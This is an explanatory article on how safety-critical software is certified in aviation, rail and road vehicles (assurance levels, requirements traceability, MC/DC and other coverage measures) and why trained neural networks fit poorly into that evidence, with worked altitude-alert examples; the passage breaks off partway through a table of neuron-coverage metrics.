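# Design understanding in safety-critical software certification, compared with neural networks

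## How safety-critical software is certified

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include software that moves an airliner's control surfaces, sets the signals that keep two trains off the same stretch of track, or brakes a car automatically. In aviation and rail, the developer must convince an authority that the software is safe enough before it enters service. This process is called certification, and road vehicles have a looser version of it. Much of the evidence concerns the design. It includes documents that explain what each part of the program is for and records of people checking that the part does that job and no other. Engineers now want to use neural networks for tasks such as recognising obstacles on a railway line. A network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, so much of the usual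 evidence has no obvious counterpart.

### From a hazard to an assurance level

Certification begins with the vehicle. Engineers list its functions and work out what would happen if each one went wrong. John Rushby points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a function can go wrong by stopping, by malfunctioning, or by doing something nobody intended.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions into five categories by their consequences. The least severe has no effect on safety. A minor condition slightly increases the crew's workload or slightly reduces the safety margin. A major one reduces the margin significantly and may injure people. A hazardous one can kill a small number of people or overload the pilots so badly that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks. A catastrophic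 one means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The more severe the condition, the rarer it must be, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic one.

The category then sets the assurance level, which determines how rigorously the developers must work. Aviation has design assurance levels (DALs) from A down to E. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) explains that the system's architecture also matters, because a backup that limits the damage can change the level a function needs.

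Rail uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, with "basic integrity" below them. The rail software standard, EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), from the European electrotechnical standards committee CENELEC, prescribes techniques for each level. A companion series, EN 50126, covers how to choose the level. SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the same techniques, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4, so rail software in practice has three grades of rigour, counting basic integrity.

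For road vehicles, the standard ISO 26262 defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. Engineers assign a level to each hazard by judging how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how likely the driver or others are to keep control. Hazards below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management.

| Rank | Aviation (DAL): worst failure condition, probability per flight hour | Rail (SIL): tolerable failure rate of the function, per hour | Road (ASIL): random hardware failure target, per hour |
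|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | A: catastrophic, 10⁻⁹ or less | SIL 4: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | D: below 10⁻⁸ |
| | B: hazardous, 10⁻⁷ or less | SIL 3: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | C: below 10⁻⁷ |
| | C: major, 10⁻⁵ or less | SIL 2: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | B: below 10⁻⁷ |
| | D: minor, 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) | SIL 1: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | A: none |
| Lowest | E: no safety effect, none | Basic integrity: none | Quality management: none |

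Reading across a row gives rank order only. A SIL 3 function is not "the same as" a level B one, because the sectors count different things. And none of these figures is a failure rate that anyone has demonstrated for a piece of software. The aviation numbers belong to failure conditions of the aircraft, to which software is one contributor. Tables that print 10⁻⁹ next to "level A" invite the misreading that level A software fails once in a billion hours. Nobody knows that, and there is, as Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* puts it, "no agreed way of calculating the failure rate" of design errors. (Rapita sells testing tools to this industry.)

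The level determines how much work is required. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, is a list of objectives, such as showing that the requirements are accurate or that the code matches the design. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* counts 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C, 26 for level D and none for level E. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 33 of its objectives must be checked by someone other than the author, compared with 21 at level B. The largest drop is from C to D, where most of the objectives about the inside of the software no longer apply, so the authority comes close to treating the program as a closed box with external requirements.

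### What the law requires

None of the three standards is itself a law, though some are more closely tied to law than others. The binding rule for an airliner in the United States is a regulation on equipment and systems, and DO-178C is one way to satisfy the software side of it. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. A company may propose another route if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. A company that chooses DO-178C should meet every objective for its software's level. In practice almost everyone chooses DO-178C, and the option to use another route matters mainly for software that doesn't fit the standard, which now includes neural networks.

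CENELEC wrote EN 50716 at the request of the European Commission, and an annex links its clauses to EU rail law. The standard replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657, and national bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw any standards that conflict with it. Delseny and colleagues describe an EU regulation that requires railway operators to assess the risk of any change to the system. Operators can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar existing one, or carry out an explicit risk analysis. An independent assessor then examines the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

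Cars have the loosest requirements of the three. New vehicle models must conform to national and international rules, but according to Delseny and colleagues, there is no certification of car equipment as such, and manufacturers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily, partly for commercial reasons.

### Why testing is not enough

This paperwork is necessary because developers can't determine how safe a complex system is just by testing the finished software. For simple devices they more or less can, and the FAA's guidance accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for systems that perform few functions and have few connections to others. For complex systems, either nobody can determine all the states the system might enter, or there are too many tests to run. The guidance then calls for development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers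 have found and corrected errors in the requirements, the design and the implementation.

One could still estimate reliability statistically, by running the software for a long time under realistic conditions and, if it never fails, inferring that it rarely will. Software does not wear out, and a program is either right or wrong on any given input. It can still have a failure rate because the inputs that trigger hidden faults arrive unpredictably, which makes failures look random from outside.

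Suppose, then, that the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). To get a 95% upper bound on the rate, find the λ at which a clean run of n hours would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a program runs for a thousand hours without failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about three per thousand hours. Showing a rate below one per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. If the developers find and fix a fault, they have a new program and, strictly, must start counting failure-free hours again from zero.

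Two papers from 1993 made this argument famous. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that if software fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, a tester should expect to wait ten billion hours to see a single failure. That is over a million years with one copy under test, and still 114 years with ten thousand copies. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run that long again, so establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours first requires a billion hours of operation without failure.

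The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a one-in-ten chance of even one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But that figure implies that the whole fleet would operate for only about a hundred million hours in its lifetime, a thirtieth of the testing the 3/n rule requires.

Butler and Finelli considered the obvious ways to avoid this infeasible testing. One is to track the failure rate as developers remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. For one experimental program, the extrapolation showed that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the rate was low enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent,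 two versions fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, however, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict, apparently because programmers find the same cases hard. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require the same infeasible testing.

The exception is software that acts only rarely and whose test cases run quickly, which takes much less time to test. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. That might help with some emergency shutdown systems, but not with a flight control computer, which handles ten or more inputs every second.

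Since test hours cannot provide enough confidence, the standards draw it from the design and from how people produced it. This evidence is not sufficient either. Littlewood and Strigini were as critical of process evidence as of testing. They argued that even if a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, someone with no prior opinion should still allow a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh will fall short. EN 50716 acknowledges that there is "no known way to prove the absence of faults" in reasonably complex safety software. The best argument for the approach may be its record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That is impressive, but it leaves out crashes in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified and the requirements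 were dangerous, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

### One function, from requirement to test

An invented example shows what design evidence looks like. An airliner needs an altitude alert, which warns the pilots when the aircraft drifts from the altitude they selected. The hazard analysis rates a missing alert as major, so the software is level C.

The *system requirement* might be that the aircraft shall warn the crew when it departs from the selected altitude by more than 300 feet. The software team derives a *high-level requirement* from this, which states what the software must do. In this case, the software must turn the alert on within one second of the deviation exceeding 300 feet and turn it off when the deviation falls below 250 feet. The lower threshold for turning it off stops the alert from flickering when the deviation stays close to 300 feet.

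Next come *low-level requirements*, detailed enough that a programmer can write code from them without further information. Ten times a second, compute the difference between measured and selected altitude, ignoring its sign. If the difference has exceeded 300 feet for five readings in a row, set the alert. If it is below 250, clear the alert. The code is then almost a transcription:

```
deviation = abs(measured - selected);
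if (deviation > 300) count = min(count + 1, 5); else count = 0;
if (count == 5)      alert = ON;
if (deviation < 250) alert = OFF;
```

An engineer added the five readings, which are not in the system requirement, so that one noisy measurement would not set off the alarm. This design decision delays the warning by about half a second, so the people responsible for system safety have to see it and agree to it.

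Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than the code, because a test based on the code would repeat its mistakes. The alert must stay off at a steady deviation of 300 feet. At 301 feet, it must come on at the fifth reading, not the fourth. It must then stay on if the deviation shrinks to 260 feet and go off at 249. When a tester tries to write a test for a dead altitude sensor, the team finds, before the aircraft flies, that no requirement covers that case and so there is no correct result to test for.

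Now suppose the program has a fifth line, which switches the alert off whenever the landing gear is down. This may well be a good idea, because pilots on final approach leave their selected altitude on purpose, but no requirement covers it. If every test runs with the gear up, every test passes. Engineers use the term "unintended function" for software behaviour that no requirement calls for. They can catch it by tracing code back to requirements and by measuring which lines the tests executed. Once they find the line, they must either justify it with a requirement, which is reviewed like any other, or delete it.

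### Design understanding

As the example shows, "design understanding" here means that someone can say why each element of the software is there and what it does, and can also show that the software contains nothing else. Showing that nothing else is there is the hardest part and the easiest to forget. Tests written from requirements are good at confirming intended behaviour but poor at ruling out anything else, because nobody writes a test for a function they don't know about.

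The FAA has tried to state the same idea without referring to any particular technology. Delseny and colleagues describe its "overarching properties" project, begun in 2016, which sets out three properties: the intended functions are right for the system, the implementation is correct with respect to them, and any part of the implementation that the intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety. The third property is a little more lenient than "nothing else is there", since it allows parts that aren't required if someone can show they are harmless, but both versions require someone to be able to identify those parts.

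A neural network makes that difficult because of how it is made. It is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed curve and passes the answer on. The developers choose the layout of the units, but training sets the weights, which can number in the millions. Delseny and colleagues concentrate on *supervised learning* as a reasonable first step towards certification. In this kind of training, developers collect examples paired with the right answers, such as images labelled "obstacle" or "clear track". A training program runs the examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The developers then freeze the weights before the system enters service. The result can still differ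 from the ideal function for three reasons: the chosen layout may be unable to express it, the examples are only a sample of the world, and the training program may settle on weights that are not the best available. In the altitude alert, the number 300 appears explicitly in a requirement, a line of code and a test. A network trained to give the same warning would also switch at around 300 feet, but the threshold would typically emerge from many weights acting together, with no single weight holding that number.

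## Tracing requirements to code and to trained weights

Traceability means keeping a trail like the number 300's for every part of a program, with written links that engineers can follow in both directions. The work is mostly clerical, but it depends on the program having parts that each do something in particular, and a trained network doesn't have such parts.

### Following the links down and up

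Engineers give every requirement an identifier, and each item at a lower level carries the identifier of whatever it serves. For the altitude alert, including the unexplained fifth line about the landing gear, the links look like this:

| System requirement | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-1: warn when more than 300 feet off | HLR-1: alert on within one second above 300 feet | LLR-1: compute the difference, ignoring its sign | Line 1 | 301 feet above and 301 feet below both set the alert |
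| SYS-1 | HLR-1 | LLR-2: set the alert after five readings in a row above 300 feet | Lines 2 and 3 | Alert comes on at the fifth reading, not the fourth |
| None | HLR-2: alert off below 250 feet | LLR-3: clear the alert below 250 feet | Line 4 | Alert stays on at 260 feet and goes off at 249 |
| None | None | None | Line 5: alert off while the landing gear is down | None |

A reviewer reads from left to right to find missing functions. If the aircraft's designers had also required a warning for a dead altitude sensor, and the programmers had forgotten it, that row would have no entry in the code column. The reviewer then reads from right to left to find code that nobody asked for, such as line 5, which has nothing to its left. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) describes the same purpose, which is to show that every line is there for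 a reason and that the code addresses every requirement.

A link is only someone's statement that one item serves another. A hurried engineer could link line 5 to HLR-2 by mistake, since both turn the alert off, and the table would still have no gaps. Reviewers must therefore read both the requirement and the code, and judge whether the code implements the requirement and nothing more. They can do this because both are legible, unlike the list of numbers that makes up a network's trained weights.

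HLR-2 has no parent either, but it is legitimate. The system requirement doesn't specify when the alert should go off, so the software team had to decide. Engineers call this a derived requirement, meaning one that has no source at the level above or that goes beyond its source. LLR-2, with its five readings, is another. Every design needs such decisions, but the people who make them know the software and may not know the aircraft, so under DO-178C the team passes derived requirements back to the system engineers, including those responsible for the safety assessment.

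The landing gear line shows how this process can reveal a hazard that a programmer looking at one line of code would have little reason to consider. Suppose the team keeps the line and writes a requirement for it. The requirement is derived, so it goes to the safety engineers, and one of them asks what happens if the gear sensor sticks at "down". The alert would stay silent for the whole flight, and nobody would know. A missing alert counts as a major failure, so the gear sensor is now part of a function that the hazard analysis had treated as unrelated to it.

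All three sectors require such links, though not to the same extent. DO-178C requires high-level requirements to be traced to system requirements from level D upward, and its objectives for low-level requirements start at level C. In rail, EN 50128, the predecessor of EN 50716, highly recommended traceability at SIL 1 and 2 and mandated it at SIL 3 and 4. ISO 26262 focuses on safety requirements, each of which must be linked to its source at the level above, to the requirement or design element that implements it at the level below, and to the specification of the test or review that verifies it.

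### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a team replaces the alert's logic with a small network. Its inputs are the last ten readings of the deviation and the position of the landing gear, which someone thought might help. Sixteen units in a middle layer feed a single output. The network has 209 adjustable numbers: 176 weights between the inputs and the middle layer, 16 weights between the middle layer and the output, and 17 constants, one added to the sum at each middle unit and at the output.

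Much of the table stays the same, including the system requirement, the high-level requirements and the tests. The code is also traceable, since a short loop that multiplies and adds can be linked to a requirement to multiply and add. But the loop would be the same if the network flew the aircraft or recognised cats. The 209 numbers make it an altitude alert, and the low-level column has no sensible entry for them. The 57th weight, for example, contributes to nearly every answer the network gives, so it would have to be linked to every requirement, as would the other 208 numbers. If every number links to every requirement, the table can no longer show that a function is missing or that an extra one is present.

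The network may well contain the extra function. If the training examples came from flights with an older alert that went silent when the gear was down, training will tend to reproduce that behaviour by adjusting the same weights that detect the deviation. The network therefore has no separate equivalent of line 5 for a reviewer to find.

AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by a research group with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA among others, observes that engineers can extract a network's weights and connections, but that these do not describe its intended behaviour. Engineers may therefore be unable to trace the network back to its requirements, and they can't use traceability to rule out unintended functions. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, compares existing standards with the way developers build learned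 systems. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee responsible for that comparison, summarises its finding that a machine produces the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs.

AVSI likens *pruning* a trained network to removing dead code. Developers often prune a network to shrink it, removing the weights and units that contribute least to its outputs, and they can sometimes remove more than 90% of it with little effect on performance. The comparison to dead code seems generous. An engineer deletes line 5 because no requirement calls for it, however much it affects the alert, but pruning removes parts of a network based only on how little they affect its output. If the landing gear strongly influences the network's output, pruning will leave that influence in place.

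### The trained model as a low-level requirement

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) look for a way to certify a neural network under the existing standards. They consider networks that developers train in advance and then freeze. Their main proposal is to put training at the system level, before the software process begins, so the software team receives the finished network as a design and only has to implement it.

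A trained network, including its weights, can be read as the low-level requirements for its code. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, offers a precedent because it covers projects where engineers express the design as an executable model and write code from it. A network fits the definition of a low-level requirement because it consists of simple arithmetic, which a programmer can turn into code with little further information, perhaps a description of the matrix operations.

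They then go through DO-178C's objectives for level D software, whose failure has only minor effects. Their findings on the objectives most relevant here are as follows.

| Objective | Applies at level D | How the network fares, according to Dmitriev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Develop high-level requirements | Yes | Engineers write them in ordinary text before training |
| Send derived high-level requirements to the safety assessment | Yes | As for any other software |
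| Trace high-level requirements to system requirements | Yes | Met automatically, because one set of requirements serves as both |
| Develop a software architecture | Yes | The network counts as a single component |
| Develop low-level requirements and send derived ones to the safety assessment | No | Not needed |
| Test the program against high-level requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs | Yes | Ordinary tests written from the requirements |
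| Show that tests cover all high-level requirements | Yes | Ordinary analysis |
| Show that parameter data files are correct and complete | Yes | Set aside, because the weights do not go into such files |

Planning, version control and quality assurance raise no special difficulty either, and the paper concludes that a level D network can meet every applicable objective.

Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model cannot achieve the traceability objectives, because nobody can map its weights to particular functions. Their argument works because level D does not require that mapping. This avoids the problem without solving it, and whether avoiding it matters remains a question.

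Level D software is almost a closed box to the certification authority, whoever wrote it, so giving a neural network the same treatment does not favour it. An objection to a level D network on grounds of traceability would probably apply to level D software in general.

Two rows of the table are less convincing, though. Tracing the high-level requirements to the system requirements is trivial if they are the same document, in which case the check can't catch any errors. The real checking has moved to the system process, where it may be perfectly good. The row on parameter data is a bigger problem. DO-178C uses this category for files, such as configuration tables, that influence how a program behaves without changing its executable code, and a file of weights seems to fit that description. But the objective for such files applies even at level D, and it would require the team to verify all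 the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues judge this impossible for a large network, so they keep the weights out of the category. Whether the weights pass therefore depends on how they are classified. The choice is defensible, given DO-331, but an assessor learns very little about the weights from a result that depends on it.

The programmer of an ordinary level D function had reasons for each line, even if the authority never asked for them, and an engineer can read the code after an incident. An engineer who inspects a neural network finds only trained weights, 209 in a small network or several million in a larger one, with no programmer's reasons behind the individual values.

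This workaround is not available from level C upwards, where low-level requirements must be accurate, consistent and traceable to the level above. Human reviewers can't establish this by reading weights. Dmitriev and colleagues think that running the model on test data could satisfy some of these objectives, much as simulation does in model-based development, but they say that it leaves traceability unresolved. If the weights are low-level requirements, nearly all of them are also derived requirements, since no higher requirement specifies their values. The team would have to send the whole weight file to the safety engineers, who could not use it.

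### Tracing the data and the training

Since nobody can trace the weights, the main proposals trace whatever produced them. Gariel and colleagues, who worked at the aircraft automation company Xwing on detecting other aircraft in camera images, list five ingredients of a network's behaviour. One can arrange them in two steps:

weights = train(training code, initial weights, training data)

output = run(inference code, weights, input)

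"Inference" here means using the finished network. If both steps are deterministic, so that the same ingredients always give the same result, then only the input varies in flight. A team that keeps exact versions of the other four ingredients can rebuild the network and reproduce any output it gave. Gariel and colleagues therefore want developers to version their datasets, so that they can reconstruct any set used during development, and to record the source and labels of each image. They also want a separate dataset for certification, ideally collected by an independent party and at least containing images from different flights.

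Dataset versions show which data went in, but someone still has to set requirements for which data *should* go in. In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) address this for a network that takes a camera image from a train, with a box marking a railway light signal, and returns what the signal shows. They regard signalling as SIL 4. The task is simple to state and easy for a driver, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels amount to a red signal in rain, in low sun or behind a branch. They note that in such cases, pairs of inputs and correct answers may be the only way to specify the behaviour, and the dataset becomes part or even all of the specification.

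They therefore want the dataset to have its own requirements and verification plan, both built on a general standard for datasets. One rule is that the data must be representative, with the important features distributed as they are in real operation. Meeting this rule takes experts in railway operations, the camera, and machine learning. The machine learning expert would notice, for example, if neighbouring frames of one video had ended up in both the training data and the test data, so that the test partly measured memorization.

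Safety engineers already have experience with certified data, but of an easier kind. An aviation database can be complete, for example by including every runway and taxiway in France. For data that configure a railway installation, EN 50128 highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and 4, which is feasible because a track layout has a clear structure. Picard and colleagues point out that in both cases the program that uses the data still describes the range of possible behaviours. Images cannot be checked against a complete list, so a statistical criterion has to replace completeness.

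EASA has turned this approach into objectives in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from 2024. Under these objectives, the applicant defines the operational design domain as a set of parameters with ranges, such as brightness or weather. The applicant then sets data quality requirements for accuracy, resolution, labelling, completeness and traceability to the data's origin, collects data from identified sources, and checks the labels against written rules. The applicant documents each operation used to prepare the data, including how missing values were filled in and how outliers were handled. Finally, the applicant divides the data into separate sets for training, choosing between candidate models and final testing, and verifies these sets against the requirements.

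For a neural network, a record of the data and training replaces the trace from code to requirement. EASA expects the applicant to trace the finished datasets unambiguously back to the source data, with every operation reproducible. The applicant also records how the error fell during training, shows that the training process is reproducible, and keeps the datasets and the tools that transformed them under version control. When data come from a supplier or an open collection, the applicant may start the trail at a later stage of the pipeline, provided that it explains how the data got there. EASA (2026) has since released a third issue for comment, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

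This scheme keeps derived requirements, in a more useful form than a file of weights. They come from human decisions about the data, the choice of model and the training. If the team discards images below a certain brightness because the labels are unreliable, it has in effect decided that the network is not for use at dusk. EASA wants evidence that such requirements reached the system engineers and the safety assessment, and that someone validated them and worked out their effects. This part of traceability applies to neural networks almost unchanged, because people made the decisions and can explain them.

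### What the data trail establishes

Suppose a signal-recognition network misreads a red signal when the sun is low behind it. With good traceability records, investigators can identify the exact version of the network, the training run that produced it and the images used in that run. They might find only forty images with the sun behind the signal, six of them mislabelled. They can then correct the labels and identify every other network trained on the same images. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists finding the root causes of anomalies as one benefit of such records.

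"Root cause" may be too strong a term, however, because the six labels are only a suspected cause. To find out whether they caused the error, the team has to retrain the network without them and see whether the error goes away. Retraining can shift every weight, so the new network might read this signal correctly but misread another that the old one got right. By contrast, an engineer who deletes line 5 of the altitude alert can say in advance what will change.

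The trail also doesn't show what the network responds to. If the red lamp sits at the same height on the mast in all the training pictures, the network might identify it by colour, position or both. The records would be identical in each case, but the difference would matter on a line where the lamps are in a different order. For an ordinary program, a record of which source code produced the binary is good enough, even though nobody reads the binary, because the source code specifies what the program will do with any input. A dataset specifies the right answer only for the examples in it, and training determines how the network handles other inputs.

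AVSI raised roughly this objection to treating the data as the specification. Given the technology it surveyed, it found that a training set was not an adequate substitute, since the set might be incomplete or unrepresentative and guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. AVSI also notes that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can alter a network's output. A reviewer can therefore check every image and agree with every label without knowing what the network learned from them.

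The data trail preserves one of the two directions of tracing, in a weaker form. For each requirement, engineers can point to the data that represent it and the tests that check it, so they have a fair chance of noticing that nobody collected any pictures in fog. Even this takes work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls it a key remaining challenge under EASA's framework to define the operating conditions, the narrower design domain and the networks, and to keep them traceable to one another. The other direction, which exposed line 5, runs from a part of the finished product back to the reason it exists. In that direction, the data trail leads only from the weights as a whole to the dataset as a whole.

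### The network as an implementation choice

Some of this difficulty might come from asking the wrong question, since requirements state what a function must do and leave engineers to choose how. On this view, a network is one more way to compute a result, its weights are constants like any others, and the existing process does not need to be replaced if the requirements are good and the tests are thorough.

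Aviation accepts numbers that nobody derived from a requirement. AVSI describes how engineers tune the feedback settings of a flight control system through simulation, laboratory work and flight tests until the aircraft handles well. Machine learning could do this tuning, and once the settings are fixed, the team can verify them by conventional methods, such as checking how far the system is from becoming unstable.

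According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the FAA's 2024 roadmap, applicants should stay within current safety processes except where these are clearly inadequate. The FAA still expects them to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable to requirements. This means linking requirements to the network's outputs, which is easier than linking them to individual weights. An early case is a level D network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, which suggests cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a computationally heavier algorithm.

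The examples are good ones, but each gives engineers a basis for checking the result that many networks lack. An engineer wrote the equation in which each feedback setting appears, so the setting has a known function even if an optimiser chose its value, and established theory connects that value to the aircraft's stability. The cruise-altitude network stands in for an existing algorithm, which testers can use to find the right answer for any input. In cases like these, it seems fair to call the network an implementation choice, at least at low assurance levels. For learned systems in general, AVSI judged current guidance "necessary but insufficient" because it could not find techniques that gave as much confidence in the finished item as those for conventional software.

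For the railway signal, testers have no equation or older algorithm that gives the right answer. A person has to label each picture before testers can use it to check the requirement to recognise a red light.

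## Structural coverage of code and of networks

Tracing depends on a reviewer noticing that a piece of code has no reason to be there. Structural coverage adds a mechanical check. Testers run the tests they wrote from the requirements, a tool records which parts of the code ran, and the team has to account for any parts that did not.

If every test of the altitude alert has the landing gear up, line 5, which silences the alert, never runs, and the coverage report lists that line as untested. A tester may have forgotten to test an existing requirement, or the requirement may be missing. Otherwise, the line performs an unintended function.

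The tests have to come before the coverage report. A tester who read the code first could write a test with the gear down. The report would then show full coverage, and nobody would learn that the line was not based on any requirement.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

*Statement coverage* means that the tests have executed every statement at least once. *Decision coverage* also requires every decision, such as the one in an "if", to have come out both true and false. Either measure exposes line 5 as it stands. But suppose the programmer had merged it with line 4:

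```
if (deviation < 250 or gear_down) alert = OFF;
```

The existing test at 249 feet makes this decision true, and the one at 260 feet makes it false. Statement and decision coverage are complete, though no test has the gear down.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. A condition is a single true-or-false item, such as `gear_down`, and a decision can combine several. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. Take a version of the alert that sounds when "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that the deviation exceeds 300 feet, B that the altitude sensor is healthy, and C that someone is pressing a test button. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

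| Test | A: deviation above 300 feet | B: sensor healthy | C: button pressed | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the alert changes, so that pair isolates A. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. A decision with n conditions usually needs n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, which for ten conditions means 11 tests instead of 1,024.

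If no requirement mentions the button, testers will stop after tests 1 to 3, which already give full statement and decision coverage. Only MC/DC shows that nobody has accounted for C.

The standards call for more coverage as the assurance level rises. The rail column below follows the older standard, EN 50128. Rail and road engineers say "branch coverage" where aviation engineers say "decision coverage".

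| Measure | Aviation (DO-178C) | Rail (EN 50128) | Road (ISO 26262) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Required at levels A, B and C | Highly recommended at SIL 1 to 4 | Highly recommended at ASIL A and B, recommended at C and D |
| Decision or branch | Required at A and B | Recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | Recommended at ASIL A, highly recommended at B to D |
| MC/DC | Required at A | No exact equivalent; "compound condition" coverage has the same grades as branch coverage | Recommended at ASIL A to C, highly recommended at D |

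The altitude alert is level C, so its team would measure only statement coverage. This catches line 5 when it is a separate line but misses it when it is merged into line 4, so at level C the result can depend on how a programmer laid out the code.

Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If a program has no code to handle a dead altitude sensor, there is no line for coverage to report as unexecuted. High coverage also isn't a reliable sign that tests are good at finding faults. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research on ordinary programs that found no correlation between the two. Coverage is good for drawing attention to code that nobody has explained.

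### One test covers a network's code

An ordinary program behaves differently in different situations largely by running different lines, but a neural network runs the same loop every time.

An altitude alert can be written as a network small enough to read. The input d is the altitude deviation in hundreds of feet, positive when the aircraft is too high and negative when it is too low. The input g is 1 when the landing gear is down and 0 when it is up.

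unit 1 = max(0, d − 3 − 20g)

unit 2 = max(0, −d − 3 − 20g)

score = unit 1 + unit 2

The alert sounds when the score is above zero. With the gear up, that happens whenever the aircraft is more than 300 feet off in either direction. With the gear down, the −20 holds both units at zero until the aircraft is more than 2,300 feet off. The network therefore contains something very like line 5, in the form of a weight. The code that runs it looks like this:

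```
for each unit:
    sum = constant[unit]
    for each input:
        sum = sum + weight[unit][input] * value[input]
    if (sum > 0) output[unit] = sum; else output[unit] = 0;
score = output[1] + output[2];
```

A single test, 400 feet too high with the gear up, gives full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage. The sum is 1 for unit 1 and −7 for unit 2, so the "if" is true once and false once. The test would still give full coverage if someone changed both −20s to zero, even though that change would remove the landing gear behaviour.

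Larger networks give the same result. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured coverage of the Python code behind 15 networks that recognised digits and photographs, steered cars or detected malicious files. For most networks, one randomly chosen input executed every line, and ten inputs did so for all 15. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network's code can meet DO-178C's coverage objectives, which start at level C, but that meeting them reveals little about the network.

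### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed to count the network's units, or neurons, in place of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test set T. With N as the set of all neurons, *neuron coverage* is:

NC(T, t) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

In the small altitude network, with t = 0, the test at 400 feet too high covers unit 1, so coverage is 50%. Adding a test at 400 feet too low covers unit 2 and raises coverage to 100%.

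The measure responds to variety in the inputs. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. The DeepXplore tool alters inputs to activate new neurons and to make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of disagreements. In one, a steering network turned towards a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. Trying to increase coverage may not have helped much. In each of three comparisons on digits, the tool found fewer disagreements when it did so (776 against 871 in one comparison), although the altered images were more varied.

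The threshold is a weak point because no requirement determines it, and an applicant could report very different coverage for the same tests by choosing a different one. Across the eight networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, the original images covered an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

Later researchers refined the measure. Several variants start by recording each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) defines the best-known ones as follows.

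| Measure | What the tests have to reach | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Each of k equal sections of every neuron's training range | sections reached / (k × number of neurons) |
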